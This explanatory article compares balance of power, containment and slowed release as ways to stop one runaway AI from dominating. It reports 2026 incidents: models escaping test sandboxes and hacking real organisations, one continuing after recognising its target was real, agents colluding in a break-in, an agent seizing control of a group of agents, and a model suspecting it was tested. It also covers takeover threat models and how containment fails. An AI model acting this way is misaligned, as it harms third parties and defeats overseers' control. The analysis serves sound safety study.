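# Preventing one runaway AI from dominating a world of many AIs: balance of power, containment and slowed release

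## How one AI could come to dominate, and three ways to prevent it

A runaway AI is one that acts outside its developer's control and gains capability or resources faster than people or other AIs can check it. The fear is that one AI, or a small group of people using one, could get ahead of everybody else and use the lead to disable its rivals or take over their computers and money, after which nobody would be strong enough to remove it. Several companies in the United States and China now compete to build advanced AI, so the other AIs might be able to stop one that breaks away. AI researchers, philosophers and international security specialists disagree about whether they could, and about whether it would be wiser to lock dangerous systems up, or to build and release them more slowly.

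### What winning would mean

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with only one decision-maker at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine (one far better than people at nearly every mental task) that nothing else could threaten, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself.

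Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. A single authority could end arms races that rival powers cannot, and he judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. His main worry was the lack of a remedy if it went wrong. When an ordinary state ruins itself, competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, neighbours may intervene, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of this can happen to a singleton, because it has no neighbours. If its surveillance were good enough to catch every internal challenge, a bad singleton might never end.

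The opposite condition is a multipolar world, in which several independent actors or AIs hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. To turn such a world into a singleton by force, an actor or AI needs a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to defeat all rivals together and keep control afterwards. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term, defining it as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts more weight on duration, requiring that the holder get its way across every lever of power and be able to keep that position indefinitely. An AI that could win a war but would lose control five years later would not qualify. The holder of such an advantage might also choose not to use it, and *Demonstrating Restraint* is largely about how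 the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use one to destroy them.

### From a small lead to lasting control

The usual account of how one AI could come to dominate starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who hold the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first developer of superintelligence will dominate everyone else. They argue that the abilities of human experts currently limit how fast AI improves, and that this limit will disappear once AIs do most or all of the research. Shortages of energy and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) would remain, but AIs might ease these too, for instance by designing better chips. The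 pace of improvement would then depend on how good the best available AI is at research, so whoever has the best AI would also improve fastest.

If a follower improves by exactly the same process as the leader, only three months later, it reaches every level of capability three months after the leader did. The delay stays the same, but the gap in capability grows as improvement speeds up. At a high enough speed, three months might separate an AI of roughly human ability from one far beyond it. The delay itself grows only if the leader does something that the follower cannot, such as buying more chips or sabotaging the follower's work.

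AI already speeds up AI research, but full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from AI, with human researchers still in control of the process. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He took METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but that the pace could by default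 increase further. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A lead in AI then has to become a lead in power. Amadori and colleagues list the means proponents have in mind, including new weapons of mass destruction, defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated industry that multiplies a country's output. Whoever held these could stop all other AI programmes by threat or attack, so no competitor could catch up.

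A very small and probably accidental version of this pattern occurred in November 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an account by Sy Campos, whose company ran a group of AI agents (AIs that carry out tasks with little supervision). One agent took over the group, froze the agent in charge and locked Campos's cofounder out of his main way of reaching the other agents. Campos's first explanation was that the cofounder had asked about an old security flaw and a content filter had stopped the lead agent from working. The incident is poor evidence that an AI was scheming for power, but it gives some idea of how a person can lose control of AI agents without anyone planning it.

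Many people doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Patell and Guest call the necessary capabilities speculative and point out that the attacker must also keep the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. The scholar Coates, whose definition they use, considers the advantage unlikely even for a country that alone has powerful AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a camp, the replacement doctrine, whose members expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all rivals. The point about retaliation seems strong when the attacker is a state, which has cities to lose. It is weaker against a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject), which may have copies in many countries and no population it cares to protect.

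Patell and Guest argue that other governments might start a preventive war if they believed, even mistakenly, that the United States was about to gain such an advantage. Those governments might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if they thought their survival was at stake.

### Takeover by an AI and takeover through an AI

People use the phrase "AI takeover" for two different outcomes. In one, a misaligned AI escapes control and takes power for itself. In the other, the AI obeys the people who command it, perhaps a government or the head of a company, and they use it to take power over everyone else. Amadori and colleagues find that control is the main point of disagreement between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine. Both expect fast progress and enormously powerful AI, but the first assumes that the operators will be able to keep a superintelligence under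 control, while the second holds that they will probably fail, with human extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result.

Research that makes AI reliably obedient lowers the risk that an AI will take over, but it may raise the risk that someone will use AI to seize power. Usurpers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, and an obedient AI would not refuse. Giving the strongest systems only to a trusted government keeps them away from criminals and rogue companies, but it does not prevent an AI takeover if the government cannot control the systems either.

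A rough way to tell the outcomes apart is to ask whether anybody can still change the AI's instructions or switch it off after the takeover. If some people can, they hold the power, but that could change with time. A ruler who won with an AI's help would then depend on it for surveillance and defence, and if the AI turned out to be misaligned, he would rule in name only.

No AI has come close to taking over a country, but smaller failures of control do happen. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported cases since July 2026 in which models under test took steps their makers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some of these models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without major consequences.

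### Who builds the strongest AI in late 2026

Three American companies lead in AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI and Google followed within ten days with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Neon 61 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and ranked it third. Zvi put it one point behind Astra and four behind Fable. He reported that Astra and Fable were level on a different composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Differences this small depend on the choice of tests, and they do not last, since new models come out so often. Neon was Google's fourth in seven weeks.

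InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI also rates Astra "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, making it the first of the company's public models to reach that level. That ability is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI already sells access to the model to ordinary subscribers.

A larger group of developers follows the three leaders. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, has begun limited testing of Grok 4.8, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. Meta also develops its own models. In China, Alibaba has released Qwen4 Max, which Zvi placed behind Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. The main American developers are often only months apart, and Anthropic estimates that it leads the big Chinese ones by six to twelve months, according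 to figures that Dima reported.

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep for their own use. METR's investigators learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express reported that such unreleased models had sped up the company's research. A rival, a regulator or another company's AI may therefore not know how far ahead the leader is, which is a problem for any strategy that relies on others noticing when one system gets far ahead.

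Most of the leading models are closed, which means that users send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the model itself. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Its developer cannot take it back after release, and users can strip out its safeguards. Shivam noted in *AI in 2026* that Amazon joined the companies publishing such models in 2026. Open weights give many people capable AI, but for now the best models are closed. In November Zvi described the gap between open and closed models as very large, with no open model yet in Fable's class.

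### Three strategies

Supporters of a balance of power want to keep the gap between AIs small enough that if one AI, or one actor equipped with AI, attacks, the others can defeat it. One way to do this is diffusion, the spread of AI capability to more people, firms and states. Its most thorough form is open-weight release. Another way is an understanding among governments. Patell and Guest mention deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities as one way to prevent a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters accept that some AIs will be dangerous and rely on the rest to hold them back.

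In containment, developers and governments limit a dangerous AI's reach by confining it and denying it copies of itself, compute and access to the outside world. The simplest tool is a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models into a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The improvement is large, but the test measured how readily the model leaves a weak sandbox, not whether a proper one would hold a model that tries to escape. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those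 of earlier Claude models, so it may behave differently outside tests.

Slowed release and pacing both gain time. Slowed release means delaying, staging or restricting who may use a new AI after it is built. For example, Anthropic released its newest model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Pacing acts earlier, by slowing the building of stronger AI. In late 2026 Anthropic added six weeks of preparation before it trains each new model. Dima reported that this rule would run until January and could be extended. The most extreme form of pacing is deciding not to build superintelligence at all. The difference between slowed release and pacing matters because an AI can run away inside the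 company that built it, and restricting who can use Mythos doesn't restrain Anthropic's own use of it.

The strategies can support each other. Restricted release can let defenders use a new model before attackers do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its code, and Help Net Security quoted the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Containing an AI gives its overseers time, and slowing the leader lets followers narrow the gap. The strategies can also conflict. Releasing a model's weights openly may help the balance of power, but nobody can contain the model afterwards. If only the most careful developer slows down, the lead may pass to a less careful one.

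How much weight each strategy deserves depends on several disputed questions. If one system can pull far ahead within weeks, a balance of power will fail when people most need it, and the case for slowing down becomes much stronger. If leads stay short, a balance of power depends on whether a slightly weaker defender can hold off an attacker. This depends in turn on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend or know to stop an attacker with given resources. That balance may differ between computer networks and engineered diseases.

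A balance of power also requires the AIs to check each other. They might instead collude against the people they are meant to serve, and OpenAI's agents did work together when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Even if the AIs do restrain one another, a few companies and governments may still control the chips and money, so wide access to AI may shift power less than it seems to. People could also hand over so many decisions to different AIs that they lose control of their own affairs, even if no single AI dominates.

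## The case for a balance of power among many AIs

### The argument of OpenAI's founders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Both feared that one company or one machine would have powerful AI while everybody else had none, so they planned to give it away. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted that sentence at the time as ending "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

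The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman for the online magazine Backchannel, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces much of the exchange. Levy asked whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used their work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, and he promised that everyone could use them.

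According to Carmichael's *Elon Musk*, Musk later told the start-up investor Y Combinator that brain implants could connect people to AI in the cloud. He said that once enough people had them, an "evil dictator A.I." would be powerless against everyone else.

Altman's comparison with people holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength. Neighbours and police can restrain a violent man because he is about as strong as each of them. They could not restrain one who was a million times stronger, however many of them were good. Well-behaved AIs therefore need to be strong enough together to stop a dangerous one, as well as outnumber it.

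Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, published his objections six days after OpenAI's announcement. He thought Levy and the founders were wrong to ask who would "use" a superhuman AI, since nobody knew how to control one. If control fails, distributing the technology only increases the number of uncontrolled machines. He also worried that publishing research would let the most careless person in the world determine when the first superintelligence was built. A careful laboratory might discover how to build one, publish its methods, and wait to build it until it had tested them, while a careless laboratory could download the same methods and go first.

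Slate Star Codex conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. There would then be many roughly equal AIs, and the main worry would be who owned them. Alexander thought even the danger of monopoly was modest in that case, because governments break up companies that grow too powerful. This is less reassuring if the government itself uses AI to seize power. His point about careless developers is harder to answer. Altman could reply that other AIs would stop whatever the careless laboratory built, but they would need time.

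### How OpenAI moved away from it

OpenAI soon stopped promising to spread AI itself and promised to spread its benefits instead. On an early version of its mission page, from when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, it pledged to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) as widely and evenly as possible. One organisation can keep a powerful system to itself and still share the proceeds, so the new aim was compatible with the concentration that the founders had feared.

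By March 2023 OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its best models. It left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, according to Futurism. Altman, who in 2015 had counted on other people's AIs for protection, warned that same week that other developers would not adopt some of the safety limits that OpenAI used (Fortune, 2023).

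In April 2026, Altman returned to the language of 2015 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralized way. He preferred the second, and wanted to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He called OpenAI's earlier worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, misplaced. But he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give people less power over AI in exchange for more resilience. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with OpenAI's earlier charter, in which the company had said its primary duty was to humanity. Altman now also expected society to deal with each new level of AI as it came.

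The Decoder noted that Altman had left out a third possibility, a field of many competing providers. He promised people access to AI, which OpenAI could give them while remaining at the centre. The omission matters for a balance of power because millions of subscribers to one model are no counterweight to it. All their copies share the model's flaws, and the company can cut any of them off. A counterweight has to be an AI that runs on computers the leading company does not own and that the company cannot switch off.

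### Many attempts instead of one

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge divides possible futures into two kinds. "AI monotheism" is the familiar story in which one AI improves itself until it holds all the power, so everything depends on whether its makers aligned it, or got it to pursue what people actually want. "AI polytheism" is a world where many AIs, perhaps trillions, compete in some kind of equilibrium. He thinks this is more likely than people used to assume, because most things in nature bring diminishing returns, and runaway self-improvement would need intelligence to be an exception.

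Polytheism gives developers more than one attempt at alignment. If the first very capable AI turns out somewhat misaligned, they can study what went wrong and correct the next one, which will probably be stronger. Engineers have solved most hard problems this way. Hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw language models like GPT-4, and researchers then would almost certainly have failed to design a way of aligning one without ever seeing it. A few years of trial and error on weaker models produced methods that worked reasonably well. But people can only learn from failures they notice and survive, and developers would learn little beforehand from an AI that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm.

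A second advantage is that companies have less to lose by coming second. If many AIs are going to coexist, a company a few months behind loses only some market share, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety than if the winner took everything. This works only if companies believe that many AIs will coexist. Those that hold the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues expect the first superintelligence to rule, so they will race anyway. Believing in a balance of power also gives people who fear a single ruler a stronger reason to keep up, because the closer they stay behind the leader, the less time it has to disable them.

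Polytheists also expect the well-behaved majority to police the rest. Every large society contains people who would rob or kill for gain, and most of these societies survive because everyone else has reasons to restrain such people. Millidge expects some people to build dangerous AIs just for fun, and thinks the many other AIs would have strong incentives to band together against the dangerous ones. Safety would then depend on the make-up of the whole population, and each additional aligned AI would help. Different developers could align their AIs to different values, provided those values overlapped enough to be decent for humans. This works only if a single attacker cannot do irreparable damage before the others respond.

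Millidge lists the conditions under which such cooperation tends to arise:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that none can simply dictate to the others.
- They can gain from trading with each other.
- They meet repeatedly and remember who cheated.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.

AIs might do better than people on the last two, since they could keep perfect records and exchange information very quickly. The first is doubtful, but Millidge points out that there is a big gap between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all of them combined, and that coalition politics takes place in this gap.

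### How large a leader a coalition can stop

Suppose one AI controls 40 percent of the world's relevant resources, such as computing power, money and weapons, and three rivals control 20 percent each. Suppose also that allies can combine their resources without loss and that the side with more resources wins. The leader would beat any single rival by two to one, but it would lose to all three together by 60 to 40.

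| What the rivals do | Leader's side | Coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three unite | 40 | 60 | The coalition wins |
| Two unite and one stays neutral | 40 | 40 | Stalemate |
| Two unite and one joins the leader | 60 | 40 | The leader wins |

The coalition needs all its members. If one rival waits to see what happens, the other two can only match the leader, and if that rival joins the leader, the other two lose.

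More generally, let L be the leader's share of all resources, n the share held by neutrals and j the share held by those who join the leader. The coalition has the remaining 1 − L − n − j, and it wins if this is greater than L + j, which simplifies to n + 2j < 1 − 2L. An actor that joins the leader therefore reduces the coalition's margin by twice as much as one of the same size that stays neutral. If no one joins the leader, the coalition can beat a leader with 30 percent as long as neutrals hold less than 40 percent, and a leader with 45 percent as long as they hold less than 10 percent. Once the leader has more than half, the right-hand side is negative and no coalition is large enough.

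Allies also waste effort arguing about who should take the risks and making different systems work together. If three rivals hold 60 percent of all resources but turn only two-thirds of that into useful force, they fight with the equivalent of 40 percent. Even if all three unite, they can only reach a stalemate against a leader with the other 40 percent. The practical limit on a leader's size is then well below half.

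The rivals also have to act before the first of them falls, when the others may not yet feel threatened. If the leader attacks one rival while the other two look on, and captures everything it owns, the leader's share rises from 40 to 60 percent and the other two can no longer stop it. Even if the fighting destroys half of the victim's resources and the leader captures only the other half, the leader ends up with 50 parts out of the remaining 90, or about 56 percent.

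The leader might also try to win over one rival by offering it half of whatever they take from the other two. If both keep the bargain, the ally doubles its share from 20 to 40 percent, but the leader rises to 60 percent and can then attack the ally. A far-sighted rival would refuse unless something forced the leader to keep its word. A rival that expected the coalition to fail might accept anyway, to delay its own defeat.

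Defenders have one advantage that the totals leave out. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, argues that rivals only need technology that can block the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than technology that can dominate everyone. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. The United States had it first, but never led the Soviet Union by enough to take control of the world. The example is imperfect evidence, because American leaders also chose not to use their monopoly for conquest, and an AI might choose differently. Whether blocking is easier depends on the offence-defence balance, which Buterin discussed in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

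Rivals can sometimes hold a leader back without any agreement. Millidge compares coalitions with frequency-dependent selection in biology. When one species spreads very successfully, others gain more by evolving to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks. Many kinds of plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet none has driven out the rest. Something similar could happen to a very widely used AI, since attackers and competitors would gain the most by studying its weaknesses. But evolution works over many generations, and this process will not stop an AI that wins within weeks.

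The calculation leaves out growth. A leader with 40 percent today may have more than half by the time its rivals have negotiated an alliance, if it can grow that quickly.

### Making the leaders share

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks a balance of power will not last unless people deliberately maintain it. His essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) starts from economies of scale. An organisation with twice the resources of its rival can often make more than twice as much progress, because it can take on projects that are too large for its rival and spread its fixed costs more widely. This widens its lead, which gives it a larger advantage later. If the larger organisation grew by 10 percent a year and the smaller by 8, a lead of two to one would become almost three to one after twenty years.

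Two things used to limit this. Large organisations became slow and wasteful, and their knowledge leaked out as employees left, competitors took products apart and customers learned how things worked. AI may weaken both limits. A company that automates its management can grow with less delay and waste, and one that offers its model only over the internet gives customers nothing to take apart. Buterin concludes that governments and the public should mandate diffusion instead of waiting for it. He suggests several tools, which would affect AI in different ways.

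**Standards mandates** require competing products to work together. The European Union, for example, made phone manufacturers adopt the same charging port. For AI, a government could require companies to let users move their records and agents to another provider. Users could then leave a dominant company more easily, although its competitors would not learn how to build a better model.

**Copyleft** is a kind of software licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires those who distribute a changed version to share it on the same terms. Altman had offered looser terms in 2015, when he told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Under those terms, a rich company can use all the shared work and contribute nothing. Copyleft prevents this, but it binds only those who build on the shared work, so a company with enough money can avoid it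 by starting from scratch.

**Taxes on proprietary technology** would let a company pay less if it shared more. They might change the behaviour of a firm weighing up ordinary profits, but they would hardly deter one that expected its secret to bring it lasting control of the world, since no tax could outweigh that gain.

**Adversarial interoperability** means connecting a new product to an existing one without its maker's permission. Examples are an unofficial app for a social network and cheap ink that fits an expensive printer. In AI, a smaller developer might train its model on the answers of a larger developer's model. Companies fight this with contracts and technical barriers, so a government that wanted more of it would mainly have to remove the legal protection for those measures.

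Buterin has the same aim for Ethereum. Blockchain Commons reported that when he announced a new mandate for the Ethereum Foundation in March 2026, he wanted to ensure that no victory in cyberspace by a person, organisation or ideology "can be total".

The argument about where markets tend to move is persuasive, but the proposed remedy is weaker. A government strong enough to make the largest companies share their technology might itself have too much power, and no world government exists that could make the United States and China share with each other. Alexander's objection also applies more strongly here, because mandatory sharing would give the technology to careless and malicious developers along with everyone else. Publishing the weights of the strongest model carries a great deal of this risk, though moving customers' records between providers carries little. Buterin himself warns that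 people may get to use a technology without gaining any control over it.

### What European history suggests

People who expect coalitions to restrain a leader are often thinking of European history. France under Louis XIV and then under Napoleon looked capable of dominating the continent, but other states repeatedly joined forces against the strongest, and no state conquered the whole continent in modern times.

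The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states respond to threats and not simply to power. A strong state alarms others more when it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive intentions. In 1701 England, the Dutch Republic and Austria formed an alliance against Louis XIV of France because his grandson had inherited Spain, so one family might come to control both countries and their empires. Ten years later the Austrian claimant to the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria. Britain then lost interest in winning Spain for him and made peace, because it did not want an ally to become the next danger.

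Some states sided with the strongest instead, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Bavaria fought for France against Austria in 1805, and Napoleon rewarded its ruler with territory and the title of king. Small states did this when the strongest state was close, help was far away and the reward was attractive. Others waited. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and he crushed Prussia a year later. By 1812 both Prussia and Austria were supplying troops for his invasion of Russia.

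Five coalitions against France failed before the sixth forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814. By then he had lost most of his army in Russia, and Bavaria had changed sides. The allies had also learned from earlier failures. At Chaumont in March 1814 the four main powers promised not to make a separate peace, which removed Napoleon's best chance of dividing them. Their victory supports the idea that coalitions can beat a leader, but it took two decades, and the allies could lose several wars and still recover.

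Europe may also be a favourable example, as ancient China gives much less reason for faith in balancing. The state of Qin faced six major rivals, whose alliances against it kept falling apart, and it conquered them one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

Some features of AIs would make coalitions easier. Eighteenth-century governments waited weeks for letters and guessed at each other's intentions, whereas AIs could negotiate in seconds. Millidge suggests that they might also read each other's code or internal states, which would make deception much harder. But such inspection might make a leader's promises to an ally as believable as the allies' promises to each other, so it does not clearly favour the coalition. It would also require rival companies to reveal their most valuable secrets to one another.

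Other features of AIs make balancing harder. Millidge asks why ancient Egypt never grew into a world empire, since each conquest should have provided the resources for the next. He answers that a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves and on officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. If he is right, the main limit on the size of empires would hardly apply to AIs, and preventing one from dominating would depend almost entirely on coalitions. Defeated countries such as Prussia and Austria also kept their people and were able to fight again, but an AI whose computers have been seized may not get another chance.

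A king could declare war on a rival state, but one company's AI has no legal right to break into another company's computers and shut down a runaway AI. Unless governments ordered it to act, a well-behaved AI would presumably stay out of the fight, and so count as neutral in the arithmetic above. Any serious plan for a balance must therefore specify in advance who may act against a runaway system and on what evidence.

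### Doubts among its supporters

Millidge does not claim that a balance would last forever. AIs could merge by combining their goals or their trained parameters, and at some point each might do better by joining the largest group than by staying independent. He concedes that the result may then be a singleton. He expects this outcome to become more likely over time, because no one can escape a singleton once it forms. If a balance had a 5 percent chance of collapsing into permanent rule in any decade, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of surviving for two centuries.

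Competition might also change what the AIs want. An AI that spends part of its resources on helping people may grow more slowly than one that spends everything on expansion, and in the long run the second kind could crowd out the first. Millidge takes this worry seriously but thinks it overlooks how often cooperation succeeds. Human kindness and fairness evolved under harsh competition because groups whose members helped each other did better. One commenter on the talk accepted that machines might develop trust and reputation among themselves, but saw no reason to be confident that they would include humans. That seems right. We can infer little about who will take part in cooperation from the fact that it succeeds, and AIs that cooperate well with one another could also do so against people.

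Supporters of a balance of power also have to accept that most of what would stop a misaligned AI from taking over would stop an aligned one from removing its dangerous competitors. Good computer security protects a hostile AI's machines as well as everyone else's, and a short lead gives an aligned AI as little time to act as a misaligned one. Making singletons impossible also means giving up Bostrom's hope that one could end arms races. The world would then have to live with dangerous AIs and keep restraining them.

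Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much people trust whoever is likely to get ahead. Somebody who gives the leading AI a 90 percent chance of being well aligned, and of obeying people who would use it well, might prefer to let it win. Somebody who puts the chance at 30 percent would settle for a much less promising balance of power instead. Altman chose the balance in 2015 because he thought a single all-powerful AI would leave nobody able to correct a mistake. That is still the best reason for it, but it holds only if the other AIs are strong enough to correct the mistake.

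## The case for containment

Supporters of a balance of power expect other AIs to fight a dangerous one, while supporters of containment want to make that fight unnecessary, or at least very one-sided. However clever an AI is, it runs on chips that somebody owns and electricity that somebody supplies, and it needs more of both to grow. If people can withhold them, it stays weak compared with everybody else. In the coalition arithmetic above, this means holding the leader's share to 1 or 2 percent, where the others can win even if most of them stay neutral. They also would not have to match the runaway AI's abilities.

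Containment works best when the developer also wants to stop the AI. If a government or company is using an obedient AI to seize power, the people guarding the AI are the ones who need to be stopped, and only outsiders can do that, for instance by withholding chips or attacking data centres.

### What a runaway AI would need

The developer is closest to the AI and can do the most at the start. It tests new models in sandboxes, so that an AI with dangerous habits cannot reach other people's computers, earn money or recruit helpers. It also guards the model's weights, because staff can stop the AI by shutting down the developer's machines, but this has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Guarding the weights also stops people from stealing the model and running it without its safeguards.

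One way to protect a model's weights is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights fill a terabyte and only a gigabyte can leave each day, copying them out would take about 1,000 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a broader effort that began in April. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic had concluded that stealing its Mythos model was now worth the effort for well-resourced attackers, and that its own staff were using too many AI agents for ordinary monitoring to be effective.

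Controls on the supply of compute would limit a runaway AI's growth. Such an AI needs chips to run more copies of itself, and far more chips to train a stronger successor. Governments can count chips and track shipments, which they cannot do with software. But these controls weaken as AI programs become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a developer can reach that ability with an eighth of the chips. Chip controls are also much better at preventing a new training run than at stopping a finished model, which needs far less hardware to run than it took to train.

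If an AI escapes and copies itself, people have to find the copies and shut them down. Cloud companies could check who is renting large amounts of computing power, banks could freeze accounts, and the owners of infected machines could wipe them. This would deprive the AI of hiding places and income, but one surviving copy may be enough to start again. If there are 100 copies and a search has a 95 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. A second search of the same quality would raise it to about 78 percent and a third to almost 99 percent, but only if the AI makes no new copies in the meantime and the survivors are no better hidden than the rest.

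### What went wrong in 2026

Containment failed in several tests in 2026, for two reasons. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had sealed the environment, but its models broke out. In tests by Anthropic and the British government, people had left the internet connection open.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems at three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs hundreds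 of thousands of tests will still see several such cases.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions about newer models from three cases. At first it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it described them as both, and faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

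The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by permitted means. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

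The Google and Meta incidents that Dima reported also happened during tests.

In Anthropic's and AISI's cases, the models acted on the outside world without copying themselves into it. Ending the test therefore ended the activity, which AISI did within about an hour of noticing. These cases are no evidence that anyone could find and remove an AI that had copied itself elsewhere. They also show that people can be slow to notice such activity. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began three days before the security team raised the alarm. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying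 to reach the third when it published its account.

Both AISI and Anthropic changed how they test. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It suspended external hacking tests of unreleased models, and both it and OpenAI paused some training, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic then built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It asked outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

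- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Let the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses beforehand, under close supervision.
- Make sure that the task has a permitted solution, since models facing an impossible task tend to look for forbidden ones.
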